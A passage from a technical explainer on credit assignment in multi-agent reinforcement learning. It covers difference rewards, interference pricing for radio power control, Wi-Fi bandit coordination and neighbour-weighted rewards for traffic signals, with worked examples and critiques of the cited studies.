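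This is the best arrangement if the sum is all that matters. It is also very unequal, and Wolpert and Tumer warn that in a factored system an agent's improvement can have "arbitrarily adverse effects" on the private utilities of others. The difference reward only guarantees that the losses are smaller than the gains. Using it also requires that somebody can decide what each agent learns from, and a guest who already cares about her own evening would have to be paid to stay in the crowd.

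The counterfactual was easy to compute because Wolpert and colleagues had written the formula for the total themselves, and because they removed the guest from this week's attendance and changed nothing else. They did not simulate how the other 167 would have learned in later weeks if she had never come. The theory does not require that simulation, but it does require the counterfactual to remove everything the agent's action influences, including its effects on other agents. Those effects are small in the bar, and the good results suggest that ignoring them did little harm. The approximation would be harder to defend in a system where one agent's move changes what all the others do next.

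### When nobody knows the formula

The main objection to difference rewards is that nobody can observe the second term, the total without the agent, because the week without that agent never happened. Computing it requires either a formula for the total or a simulator that can run the same moment again. Tumer and Agogino used a simulator in 2007, running an air traffic simulation once more for each agent. For many real systems, neither a formula nor a simulator is available.

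Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, propose learning the formula from data. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, builds on REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed it. If the reward function is known, Dr.Reinforce replaces those rewards with aristocrat utilities. If it is unknown, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a neural network to predict the team's reward from the state and everybody's actions. Agent i then receives

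r − Σ πᵢ(b | s) · R̂(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

where r is the reward the team actually got, πᵢ(b | s) is the probability that the agent takes action b in state s, and R̂ is the network's prediction. The sum runs over the agent's own actions. An agent with five actions needs five predictions, however many teammates it has.

An error in the network's prediction makes learning noisier but doesn't change its average direction. Suppose an agent takes two actions equally often, and they earn the team 5 and 3. A correct network predicts an average of 4, so the agent's signals are +1 and −1. If the network wrongly predicts 10, the signals become −5 and −7. Both signals now discourage the action just taken, but the signal for the worse action does so more strongly. Because the probabilities of the two actions must add up to one, the agent still shifts towards the better action at the same average speed.

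Castellini and colleagues claim this for the whole stream of future rewards, but their proof assumes that the terms subtracted at later steps don't depend on what the agent does now, which isn't true in general. Suppose a move puts the team in a position where it will earn 10 at the next step, whatever the agent then does. The difference reward at that step is zero, so the agent never gets credit for the move.

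The experiments compared Dr.ReinforceR with COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a widely used method from 2018. COMA also subtracts a counterfactual, but it takes both terms from a critic, a network that predicts the team's long-run return. This return is harder to learn than the immediate reward, because the critic's training targets include its own changing predictions. Prediction errors also matter more, because COMA uses a prediction where Dr.ReinforceR uses the observed reward.

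In one task, a team on a 10 × 10 grid had to spread out over as many landmarks as it had members. With three agents, Dr.ReinforceR and COMA both learned well. In larger teams, Dr.ReinforceR stayed ahead of COMA, but both fell short of the version with the true reward function, which kept performing well. In the other task, the team had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.ReinforceR matched or nearly matched the version with the true reward function at every team size, and with five or eight agents COMA did worse than agents that learned without any counterfactual.

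The network's accuracy probably explains the gap between the two tasks. Castellini and colleagues tested the network on randomly chosen states and actions, including ones the agents rarely tried. Its errors grew with team size in the landmark task but stayed low in the prey task. Computing a counterfactual requires estimates for actions the agent did not take, and the network has the least data on those. All methods used learning rates tuned for three agents, so some of the decline in larger teams may come from learning rates that didn't suit them.

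### Estimated and re-run counterfactuals in 2026

Learned counterfactuals still have this weakness. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulated wildfire that can restart from any saved moment with the same random events. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight the fire on a 64 × 64 grid. An agent's difference reward is the burning that its latest water drop or firebreak prevented in that one step, measured by comparing runs with and without that action. Both runs must have the same random events, because the variance of the reward was 934 times larger when their randomness was independent.

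The burn score measures how long the cells of the map burned. It was 26.6% with a shared team reward. A simple bonus for treating ground at or next to the fire lowered it to 24.7%, and the exact difference reward lowered it to 20.9%. The difference reward beat both alternatives in all eight pairs of runs. Credit from a critic like COMA's gave 27.0%, no better than the shared reward.

Yet the four critics that Moghaddasi examined did well on the usual test, explaining over 90% of the variation in the team's returns. When he replayed the alternatives to the end of the fire, he found that the critics had given individual actions 9 to 42 times too much credit. This error alone may not matter, because the learning algorithm rescales the credit. It is more worrying that each critic ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as it had before training.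 The replays were too noisy to show the correct ranking. Moghaddasi did not test a network like Dr.ReinforceR's, which predicts only the immediate reward, so his results are stronger evidence against COMA's kind of estimate than against Castellini's.

A simpler model of the reward can work if it suits the task. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members act one after another, each seeing what came before. Its method fits a number to every action of every agent so that the sum approximates the team's reward. It then uses these numbers to compute a version of the aristocrat utility. In a simulated task with two agents, the method did slightly worse than a shared reward. With ten, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) was 0.102, compared with 0.125 for the shared reward. The advantage grew with the size of the team, as expected from the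 noise argument.

But a sum of separate numbers cannot represent a bar, because the value of going on Friday depends on who else goes. Deshmukh and colleagues show this with two agents that earn 1 if their choices are both odd or both even and lose 1 otherwise. The simple sum had a regret of 0.144, worse than the shared reward's 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced the regret to 0.084. With 168 guests and seven nights, that would take 687,372 terms, which still would not fully capture crowding because it depends on more than pairs of guests.

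With teams of language models, researchers can avoid estimation because the agents communicate in text, which is easy to restore. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, return to the point where an agent wrote a message, replace it with a different one, and let the rest of the team finish the task again. They tested this on a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems, one planning and the other writing the solution. With four re-runs per message, the ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking from 16 separate re-runs, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Pairs trained with credit from the re-runs solved 82.8% of the problems in a standard test set, against 74.5% for pairs trained with one shared score.

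Re-runs require many extra reward evaluations, however. In Deshmukh and colleagues' simulated task, every method could evaluate the reward the same number of times. The re-run method had the highest regret at every team size because it used so many of its evaluations on counterfactuals that it had few left for learning.

A shortcut that takes less computation is to delete an agent's contribution and see how the result changes, as *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes. With deletion, the choice of default starts to matter. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe one region of an image and another combines their findings. When one region is missing, the combining agent gets an input unlike any it normally sees, and the change in the report partly reflects how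 well it handles that unusual input. Chen and colleagues show that deletion shifts the credit for every message an agent might have written at that point by the same amount, so those messages are still ranked correctly, but comparisons between agents can be wrong.

Even a full re-run is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results and the contents of any memory. If an agent has changed something outside the text, restoring the text does not undo that change, so the re-run starts from a different situation.

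## Radio transmitters that announce what interference costs them

A radio receiver can measure the interference it receives, calculate how much data rate it loses as a result, and report that loss to the transmitters responsible. With these reports, each affected agent only has to calculate its own loss, whereas difference rewards require someone to know the formula for the whole system's performance.

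### Signal, interference and noise

A link is a transmitter together with the receiver it serves. When several links use the same frequency at once, each receiver picks up its own transmitter's signal plus weakened copies of the others'. How well it can decode the signal depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR:

SINRᵢ = gᵢᵢ · pᵢ / (Iᵢ + n), with Iᵢ = Σ gⱼᵢ · pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the power of transmitter i, and the channel gain gⱼᵢ is the fraction of transmitter j's power that reaches receiver i. Iᵢ is the interference from all other transmitters, and n is background noise. The link can carry at most log₂(1 + SINRᵢ) bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, or "bits" for short.

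In an invented example, two links, A and B, each have a direct gain of 1, a cross gain of 0.5, noise of 0.1 and a maximum power of 1. If both transmit at full power, each has an SINR of 1/0.6 = 1.67 and gets 1.42 bits, for a total of 2.83. If B switches off, A's SINR rises to 10 and A alone gets 3.46 bits.

More power raises a link's own rate, whatever the other link does. Two learners that saw only their own rates would therefore both end up at full power. Huang, Berry and Honig (2006) show in *Distributed Interference Compensation for Wireless Networks* that full power for both is the only equilibrium when links exchange no information, and that it can be far from the best outcome.

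### One price per receiver

In their scheme, each link announces a single price, which is the rate at which its utility would fall if the interference at its receiver rose:

πᵢ = −∂uᵢ/∂Iᵢ

The utility uᵢ can be any function that rises with the link's SINR but flattens out. Each transmitter then chooses the power that maximises

uᵢ − pᵢ · Σ gᵢⱼ · πⱼ

The sum runs over the other links. Each price is multiplied by the channel gain, which is the fraction of the transmitted power that reaches the other receiver. The charge works like Pigou's tax, except that the affected agents calculate the rate.

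Suppose utility is simply the data rate. The price is then 1.44 · gᵢᵢpᵢ / [(Iᵢ + n)(Iᵢ + n + gᵢᵢpᵢ)], where 1.44 converts natural logarithms to bits. If A starts at full power and B at 0.6, one round goes as follows:

1. Receiver A picks up interference of 0.3 and announces a price of 2.58 bits per unit of interference. Receiver B picks up 0.5 and announces 1.20.
2. Half of each transmitter's power reaches the other receiver, so B faces a charge of 1.29 per unit of power and A a charge of 0.60.
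3. B maximises log₂(1 + p/0.6) − 1.29p, which gives a power of 0.52. A stays at full power, where a little more power would still add 1.03 bits per unit.

In the next round, A's receiver has less interference but announces a higher price, 2.95, because extra interference does more damage to a clean signal than to an already poor one. B cuts its power to 0.38, then 0.15, then zero. The total is now 3.46.

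The outcome is different if both links start at full power. Both prices are then 1.50, so each transmitter is charged 0.75 per unit of power, but its last unit adds 0.90 to its own rate. Neither has a reason to cut back, and the total stays at 2.83. A small cut by B would lower the total, and B would have to cut its power by more than half before the total rose above 2.83. The price measures only the effect of a small change in interference, so the transmitters cannot tell from it what a large change would achieve.

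Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can have several resting points, including local optima that are not the best overall. They prove that this cannot happen if every link always transmits with at least a little power and the quantity −γu″(γ)/u′(γ), where γ is the SINR, stays between 1 and 2 without spanning that whole range. This quantity measures how quickly further improvements in the SINR lose their value. Under these conditions there is one best set of powers, and the links reach it from any starting point, even if they update their powers and prices at different times. The logarithm of the SINR meets the condition on the quantity, which is exactly 1 in that case, but the data rate does not, because its quantity is γ/(1 + γ), which is always below 1.

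In a simulation with ten links in a 10 × 10 metre area and logarithmic utilities, the scheme reached the optimum about ten times faster than a method that adjusted powers in small fixed steps. Optimisation algorithms still use such prices. *The Interference-Conjugate Transform* (2026) computes each link's power from the total price of the interference it causes.

### Silencing a link

The total rate in the example is highest when B gets nothing, and the choice of utility determines whether the scheme can reach that outcome. With the logarithm of the SINR as utility, the price becomes 1/(Iᵢ + n). From the same starting point, B now raises its power from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 1, and both links get 1.42 bits. The logarithm falls without limit as a link's power approaches zero, so no gain to A could make up for silencing B. The measurements and the update rule are the same as before, but the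 total rate is 0.63 bits below the best total.

The links could also take turns. If each transmits alone half the time, each averages 1.73 bits, which is better for both than transmitting together. One way to arrange this is to multiply each link's rate by a weight that grows while the link gets little service. A silenced link then counts for steadily more in the total until it is worth switching on.

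### Learning from the whole loss

Standard algorithms for power control collect the gains between all links at a central computer and solve the problem again whenever the channels change. Nasir and Guo (2018), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Power Allocation in Wireless Networks*, instead train a neural network that each transmitter can run by itself. The method is Q-learning, with the network in place of the table. All transmitters use the same network but feed it their own measurements. The reward for transmitter i is

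rᵢ = wᵢCᵢ − Σ wₖ(Cₖ₍₋ᵢ₎ − Cₖ)

where Cᵢ is link i's data rate and wᵢ is its weight in the total. The sum runs over the neighbours that receive i's signal at more than five times the noise level, and Cₖ₍₋ᵢ₎ is the rate neighbour k would have had without interference from i.

Nasir and Guo call their penalty a price and cite Huang and colleagues for it, but it covers the neighbour's whole loss. When A and B are both at full power, A loses 2.04 bits to B's interference. Huang's scheme charges B only 0.75, because the price is low when A's receiver is already noisy, and the scheme applies that price to all of B's power. Under the whole-loss rule, B's reward is about −0.6, and it would get zero by switching off. So if A stays at full power, B learns to switch off, which Huang's prices could not make it do from this starting point. B's reward is the total with B transmitting, 2.83, minus the total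 with B silent, 3.46, so it is a difference reward with silence as the default, except that it leaves out distant links. But the rule gives A the same reason to switch off, so the links still have to learn which of them should do it.

Time is divided into slots of 20 milliseconds. A transmitter has the current gain to its own receiver, but its neighbours' reports are one slot old. It considers at most five links that disturb it and five that it disturbs, and chooses among ten power levels. A transmitter that has switched off keeps following the links it last disturbed to determine when to switch back on. During training, a central computer gathers every transmitter's experience and calculates the rewards. After training, each transmitter chooses its power level on its own in less than half a millisecond.

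The simulations compared the learned method with two standard algorithms, WMMSE and FP, which had complete and current information. These are the average rates per link in bits, with transmitters 1 kilometre apart:

| Method | 19 links | 50 links | 100 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained on the same layout | 2.78 | 2.28 | 1.92 |
| Learned, trained on another layout of 19 links | 2.50 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
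| WMMSE | 2.66 | 2.17 | 1.90 |
| FP | 2.58 | 2.13 | 1.88 |
| FP with information one slot old | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Full power | 1.37 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

The learned method can beat WMMSE and FP, which have more information, because neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best powers. Its lead over WMMSE shrinks from 0.12 bits to 0.02 as the network grows, which Nasir and Guo attribute to the limit of five neighbours. The lead also depends on training for 800 simulated seconds on the layout used in the test. When trained on another layout, the method does about as well as FP with old information, and slightly worse with 100 links.

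When the weights favoured poorly served links, the result depended on the distance between transmitters. Scores here are the sum of the logarithms of the links' average rates. At 1 kilometre, the learned method scored 21.25, slightly above WMMSE's 20.69 and FP's 20.88. At 200 metres, the shortest distance tested, it scored 26.25, well below WMMSE's 29.12 and FP's 28.27.

All of this assumes accurate measurements and was tested only in simulation. A follow-up, *Deep Actor-Critic Learning for Distributed Power Control in Wireless Mobile Networks* (Nasir and Guo, 2020), also uses simulations, but lets the transmitters choose any power level and allows the devices to move. *FedCritic-MIMO* (2026) models a delayed harm that a penalty for the current slot leaves out. Interference slows a neighbour's link immediately, but it also lengthens the neighbour's queue of waiting data, which changes whom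 the neighbour serves first later.

### Wi-Fi networks that experiment with their settings

Wi-Fi is more complicated because devices listen before they transmit and wait if they detect a signal above a certain threshold. Raising the threshold lets more devices transmit at once but risks collisions. Lowering transmission power reduces interference with neighbouring networks but weakens the network's own signal.

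*Potential and Pitfalls of Multi-Armed Bandits for Decentralized Spatial Reuse in WLANs* (Wilhelmi, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) treats each network as a bandit whose arms are combinations of channel, power and threshold. It mainly uses Thompson sampling, in which the learner keeps an uncertain estimate of each arm's payoff, draws a random value from each estimate and plays the arm with the highest draw. A selfish network's reward is its own throughput, the amount of data it delivers per second, as a share of what it would get alone. An "environment-aware" reward is instead based on the lowest throughput among the overlapping networks. This reward reflects how the worst-off neighbour is doing, but doesn't measure how much the learning network reduced that neighbour's throughput.

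In a simulation of two networks, one better positioned than the other, selfish learning gave the stronger network its maximum throughput and starved the weaker one. The environment-aware reward ended the starvation but somewhat lowered the stronger network's throughput. With four networks in equally good positions, both rewards led to the best settings. When the researchers moved the receiving devices to places with more interference, neither reward did. The best result then required all four networks to use low power at once, and any network that tried this alone suffered interference from neighbours transmitting at higher power.

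In 50 random layouts with two to eight networks, both kinds of learning gave higher average throughput than fixed settings. Selfish learning had the higher average of the two in the denser layouts. It also divided throughput more evenly on average, but this did not guarantee the worst-off network a decent minimum. Protecting that network became harder as the number of neighbours grew.

The environment-aware reward also requires a decision about which neighbours to include, much as the smart cameras had to find out which other cameras mattered. Wilhelmi and colleagues describe a network that sits between two others and is starved only when both transmit at once. Neither of the two interferes with it enough alone to count it as a neighbour, so neither learns to hold back. Including every network solves this case, but then a network whose reward includes an unrelated one with permanently poor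 reception keeps changing its own settings, because nothing it does improves the reward. Wilhelmi and colleagues also assume that each network can estimate its neighbours' throughput perfectly by listening.

*Coordinated Multi-Armed Bandits for Improved Spatial Reuse in Wi-Fi* (Wilhelmi, Bellalta and colleagues, 2024) has the networks send each other their rewards instead. In its simplest test, two networks each choose a power of 10 or 100 milliwatts and one of two thresholds. For the best result, both must use low power and the higher threshold. ε-greedy learners with a selfish reward chose this combination 4.5% of the time. They chose high power and the lower threshold 92% of the time, because a network that switched alone was exposed to the other's interference. When each learned from the average of both rewards, they chose the best combination 92% of the time.

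When the same learners received the lower of the two rewards, they chose the best combination only 2% of the time. The first network to reduce its power does badly until the other follows, so a reward based on the worse-off network penalises this first step heavily. Thompson sampling, which explores more, chose the best combination 58% of the time with the same reward. Across the study's simulations, sharing rewards raised average throughput by 15% and the lowest throughput by 210% over current Wi-Fi operation.

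### Tests on real radios

The next Wi-Fi standard, planned for 2028, will let access points coordinate their transmissions. In *Coordinated Spatial Reuse Scheduling With Machine Learning in IEEE 802.11 MAPC Networks*, Wojnar, Ciężobka and colleagues (2025) use bandit algorithms to decide which access points should transmit together, and test the method in simulation and on real hardware.

A central controller runs the bandits at three levels. The first chooses which access points join a transmission, the second chooses which device each of them serves, and the third sets their power. All the bandits involved receive the same reward, the total data rate of that transmission. For fairness, the controller picks the first access point and its device at random, so every device regularly gets a turn even if serving it lowers the total data rate.

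In 24 simulated open spaces, the bandits raised the total data rate by an average of 80% over ordinary Wi-Fi. The hardware test used three access points and six devices in a laboratory at Ghent University. Each access point served one device a metre away and another 6 to 8 metres away, where the coverage areas met. The bandits chose among three power levels and received rewards based on whether the transmissions arrived. Wojnar and colleagues report that the method adapted to real conditions. Wilhelmi and colleagues cite a prototype of centrally coordinated transmission that raised useful throughput by 33%.

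The hardware test shows that bandits with a shared reward can run on real radios. It provides less evidence about interference prices, because the access points announced none and a single controller made all the decisions over wired connections. That arrangement suits a factory or shopping mall with one owner, but not a block of flats where every household runs its own network.

Learning from one shared reward also slowed as the number of access points grew. In simulated buildings with one access point per room, the three-level method needed 690 steps for four rooms and 120,000 for twelve. With sixteen rooms, it found no advantageous settings within 200,000 steps. When the researchers divided the sixteen rooms into clusters with separate learners, 1,040 steps were enough.

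### Old prices and the cost of messages

Huang and colleagues' proof allows links to update at different times, but it assumes that the channel gains stay fixed. When people or devices move, a price may reflect conditions that have already changed. In Nasir and Guo's results for FP, using information that was one slot old lowered the average rate only from 2.55 to 2.54 bits when the channels changed slowly, but from 2.58 to 2.44 at their usual speed of change and from 2.61 to 2.39 when each slot's fading was unrelated to the last. The learned method, trained on the same layout, stayed at about 2.8 bits in all three cases. It had been trained with old reports and always had a current measurement of its own link. *Asynchronous Decentralized Stochastic Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2017) handles delays by adjusting interference prices in small steps, using whatever delayed information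 has arrived.

When a transmitter is silent, its neighbours can't measure the interference it would cause. Nasir and Guo's transmitters then use the measurement from the last slot in which they were active. Huang's scheme avoids the problem by having receivers regularly send out a test signal, called a beacon. Each transmitter measures how strongly the beacon arrives and assumes that the gain is the same in the other direction.

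The prices themselves require little communication. Each link announces one number, however many neighbours it has, and Huang and colleagues report that performance drops little if only nearby transmitters receive it. *Interference-Constrained Pricing for D2D Networks* (2016) uses a single price for all devices, which a base station broadcasts to those that interfere with it. One price is enough because all the interference that counts arrives at the base station. But the base station picks the price that brings in the most revenue within an interference limit, and that price may not equal the harm done by an extra unit of interference.

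Training requires additional messages. Nasir and Guo's central computer sends every transmitter a new copy of the neural network's 36,150 parameters every 2 seconds during training, which requires connections of about 1 megabit per second. In *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management* (2025), base stations share only some of their experiences, selected using an interference threshold. In simulation, this worked almost as well as sharing all of them.

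Messages sent by radio also use the resource that the links are meant to save. Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024) assumed that exchanging rewards adds no overhead and that no message gets lost, so part of their 15% gain could disappear in practice. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this overhead by adding a fixed amount to a transmitter's power for every message it passes on.

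### Overstated prices

Huang's scheme assumes that links announce their true prices, although a link loses nothing by announcing a higher one. Huang and colleagues show that self-interested links would each announce a price high enough to force all the others down to their minimum power.

In the two-link example, the true price at full power is 1.50. If A announces 5 instead, B faces a charge of 2.5 per unit of power. Even B's first unit of power would add only 2.4 to its own rate, so B switches off and A's rate rises from 1.42 to 3.46. The false price raises the total rate in this example because true prices had left the links at the worse resting point. But B can also announce a false price, and if both announce 29 or more, neither transmits and the total rate is zero.

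This scheme lacks the payment rules that can make honest reports the most profitable choice. Huang and colleagues suggest building the algorithm into the handsets so that owners can't easily change it. The beacons would need protection too, because a receiver that sends its beacon too strongly makes its neighbours overestimate the harm they do and cut their power too far.

Another approach is not to let affected agents set the penalty. In *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026), an agent that is already sending pulses on a frequency counts as its owner. If a second agent transmits between those pulses, only the second agent receives a penalty. An agent that only listens on an occupied frequency receives a penalty one thirtieth as large, which discourages it from staying there. The owner can't raise the penalty by exaggerating the harm, but it also has no reason to move, even when it could change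 frequency more easily than the newcomer.

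## Traffic lights that count their neighbours' queues

A traffic light clears its queue by sending cars on to the next junction. If that junction is already busy, its queue grows, but the first junction's detectors register only that the cars have gone. A reinforcement learner that controls one junction and is penalised only for its own queue will therefore learn to pass cars on as fast as it can. A single learner for the whole network could take every queue into account, but it would have too many options. Five signal settings at each of 25 junctions give 5²⁵ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁷.

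Unlike the radio links, the junctions don't need to calculate a figure for the harm, because road detectors already count the waiting cars. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives each junction its own learner and adds the other junctions' rewards to that learner's reward, with less weight the further away they are.

### A penalty that fades with distance

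Every five seconds, each junction picks one of its phases, such as green for east–west traffic going straight. Its local reward r is minus the number of cars queueing on its incoming lanes. In some tests there is also a penalty for how long the first car in each lane has waited. Junction i then learns from

r̃ᵢ = Σ α^d(i,j) · rⱼ

The sum runs over all junctions, and d(i,j) is the smallest number of road links between junctions i and j. The spatial discount α lies between 0 and 1. A junction's own reward has weight 1, a direct neighbour's reward has weight α, and the reward of a junction two links away has weight α².

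In an invented example, a junction has 10 waiting cars, its four neighbours have 5 each, and no other junction matters. A green phase would send 6 of the 10 cars to the neighbours, where they would hold up 3 more, so the neighbours' combined queue would grow from 20 to 29.

| Discount α | Reward now | Reward after the green phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −4 |
| 0.75 | −25 | −25.75 |
| 1 | −30 | −33 |

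With a discount of 0, the junction gains 6 by sending the cars on. With a discount of 1, it loses 3, which is the true change in the total. At 0.75 it would lose slightly, so it holds the cars back, but below two thirds it would send them. A discount below 1 understates the neighbours' loss, so the junction can still gain by doing some harm.

Chu and colleagues set the discount to 0.75 per link, which still gives distant queues a lot of weight. The junction in the middle of a 5 × 5 grid has four others one link away, eight at two links, eight at three and four at four. The total weights at these distances are 3, 4.5, 3.4 and 1.3, compared with 1 for the junction's own queue, so the rest of the grid together counts about 12 times as much.

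A discount of 1 would give every junction the total reward and bring back the credit assignment problem. Chu and colleagues give another reason to discount, based on their learning method, advantage actor-critic. Each junction has one network, the critic, that predicts the long-run reward, and another, the actor, that makes a phase more likely if it turns out better than predicted. The critic receives data only from its own junction and its direct neighbours, which is too little to predict the total for a whole city. A discounted reward depends more on the traffic covered by that data.

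Each junction also receives its neighbours' latest policies, the probabilities with which they chose among their phases one step, or five seconds, earlier. This eases the moving target problem, because the critic's estimates can reflect what the neighbours have learned. Traffic changes little in five seconds, so the information is still useful when it arrives. The junctions' neighbours can be read from the road map, whereas the smart cameras had to detect which neighbours mattered.

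### A synthetic grid and the streets of Monaco

The first test simulated an hour of traffic on a 5 × 5 grid. After 15 minutes the main flows began to shrink and flows in the opposite direction built up. Chu and colleagues trained the learners for about 1,400 simulated hours and evaluated them over ten more. The average reward for the whole grid was −414 with the new method and −845 with what the paper calls independent actor-critic learners. A greedy rule that always gives green to the phase with the most approaching cars scored −972, and independent Q-learning with a linear model scored −1,409. With the new method, queues were longer early in the hour, when the grid was less loaded, but the grid recovered faster from the later congestion.

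The second test used a map of part of Monaco with 30 signalled junctions of different shapes and simulated peak-hour traffic. The reward counted only queues here, because adding waiting times made it too hard to predict. These are averages over time, except for the delay per trip, which is an average over trips:

| Measure | New method | Independent actor-critic | Greedy rule | Independent Q-learning |
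|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue (cars) | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| Delay at junctions (seconds per car) | 23.5 | 60.7 | 65.5 | 100.3 |
| Delay per trip (seconds) | 114 | 165 | 144 | 207 |
| Trips completed per second | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Chu and colleagues suggest that the central area jammed under the other controllers because the junctions upstream greedily maximised their own flow. That may be true of the greedy rule, but it is a less obvious explanation for the independent actor-critic learners because, according to the paper's formulas, they learn from the total reward of the road network. They are independent only in that each has its own neural networks and doesn't know its neighbours' policies.

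The comparison therefore changes both the discount (from 1 to 0.75) and the information about neighbours' policies, and the results don't show how much each contributed. They also don't include an actor-critic learner whose reward counts only its own queue. It is a little worrying that the greedy rule, which learns nothing, matched or beat the independent actor-critic learners on queues and trip delay in Monaco. Chu and colleagues advise caution before installing such controllers on real streets.

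### Tests that vary only the reward

A follow-up, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (2020), compares learning curves for spatial discounts of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and reports the best value for each learning method. The comparison isolates the effect of the discount, but only near the top of its range, so it gives little evidence of how junctions would behave if they counted only their own queues.

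*SocialLight* (2023) compares two ways of using neighbours' rewards, with the same network design and inputs. In one, each junction receives the sum of its own and its neighbours' rewards. In the other, it receives credit only for its marginal contribution to that sum, much like a difference reward. Junctions given marginal credit learned faster and more steadily, and produced shorter trips and less delay on traffic they had not trained on. A spatial discount reduces the noise from changes that a junction didn't cause, but doesn't remove it.

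*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (Zhao and Li, 2026) varies how many neighbours' rewards each agent counts. Each agent gives full weight to the rewards of all agents within a chosen distance and ignores the rest. In one game, the action that earns an agent the most reward harms the agents downstream. The team return was −159 when agents counted only their own reward and +158 when they counted neighbours within a distance of one step or more. The results hardly varied across the five training runs.

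In the other three games, counting neighbours made little difference, and the best distance was 0 or 1. The agents already bore part of the harm they did. For instance, neighbours that chose the same resource had to split its value. So the benefit of counting neighbours depends on how much of the harm an agent escapes. A junction on a one-way street escapes nearly all of it as long as the next street has room.

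Zhao and Li also prove that when each decision affects only the current step, an agent should count exactly those neighbours whose rewards depend on its action. Omitting an affected neighbour biases the learning, while including an unaffected one only adds noise. By that standard, a discount of 0.75 gives too little weight to losses at adjacent junctions and too much to what happens at distant ones. In traffic, however, an action's effects spread over many steps, and the set of affected junctions grows with time.

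Information about neighbours can also harm learning, depending on how the learning rule uses it. Many methods limit how much a policy can change in one update by checking the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Some multiply the ratios of all agents, so small changes compound. If each of 196 ratios were 1.05, their product would be about 14,000. On a road network with 196 junctions, Zhao and Li found that learning collapsed with the full product but worked normally when each junction used only its own ratio or those of its neighbourhood.

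### How far an effect travels

A mathematical argument supports ignoring distant junctions. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study agents on a network where effects travel at most one link per step, because an agent's next state depends only on its own action and the current states of itself and its direct neighbours. Each agent's policy uses only its own state, its reward depends only on its own state and action, and no reward exceeds r̄. Qu and colleagues note that the results extend to rewards and policies that also depend on direct neighbours. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves the decay of influence with distance for policies that use neighbours' states.

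Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the long-run reward that agent i expects when the whole network is in state s and the agents take the joint action a. Compare this with a second situation (s′, a′) that is identical within κ links of agent i but can differ in any way further out. Then

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ c · ρ^(κ+1)

where c is a constant and ρ is below 1. The bound shrinks exponentially as κ grows, which Qu and colleagues call the exponential decay property.

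Time discounting alone is enough to prove this property. Suppose κ is 3, so the nearest difference is four links away and needs at least four steps to reach the agent. With a time discount of γ, the rewards from then on add up to at most r̄ · γ⁴/(1 − γ). It therefore holds with c = r̄/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ, however strongly the agents affect one another.

This guarantee is weak for traffic lights. Chu and colleagues used γ = 0.99 with five-second steps. If a junction ignored everything beyond its direct neighbours, the bound would be 0.99², or 98%, of the largest possible value. To reduce it to 10%, the junction would have to consider everything within about 230 links, but the Monaco map had only 30 signalled junctions.

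A better bound also requires fast mixing. From any starting state of the network, the probabilities of each agent's own states and actions must come within c′ · μᵗ of a fixed long-run pattern after t steps, where μ is below 1. The property then holds with ρ = γμ and c = 2c′r̄/(1 − γμ). With invented values of c′ = 1 and μ = 0.5, ignoring everything beyond the direct neighbours would cause an error of at most 1% of the largest possible value. The size of a useful neighbourhood therefore depends on how quickly the effects of past traffic fade.

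Qu and colleagues use the property in a learning algorithm. Each agent estimates its long-run reward from the states and actions within κ links, which causes an error of at most c · ρ^(κ+1). It then adjusts its policy using the estimates of all agents within κ links. If L limits how strongly a small change in the policy's parameters affects the logarithm of an action's probability, the error in the direction of that adjustment is at most

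c · L · ρ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ)

The algorithm gets close to a point where no small change in the policies would help, though a larger change might. The proof also requires smooth policies and enough exploration to visit every combination of states and actions in each neighbourhood. The number of combinations rises steeply as κ grows. On a large grid, 5 junctions lie within one link and 13 within two. If each had ten combinations of state and action, the agent would need 10⁵ estimates in the first case and 10¹³ in the second.

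This supports ignoring distant junctions, but not discounting nearby ones as Chu does. Qu and colleagues' agents give full weight to every junction within κ links. A loss at a neighbouring junction is as bad for the city as an equal loss at the agent's own, and if an agent has little influence on distant junctions, their rewards already vary little with its actions.

### When a queue spills back

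Qu and colleagues include a traffic network among their examples, although they ran their experiments on synthetic problems and wireless communication. In the traffic model, each queue holds at most S cars. When the light is green, cars leave a road whether or not the next one has room, and any that would push the next road's queue above S disappear from the model. On a real street, those cars would stay where they were and block the junction behind them, and the jam could spread back through several junctions.

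The general bound can still hold when a full road delays traffic on the road behind it, because this is an interaction between neighbours and the bound covers influence in both directions. It fails if a jam passes through several junctions within one step. That is unlikely when a step lasts five seconds, but more plausible in *HONEST-CAV* (2026), where the junctions decide once per signal cycle. The bound also fails if drivers hear of a jam and change their route several junctions away, because the effect skips the roads in between.

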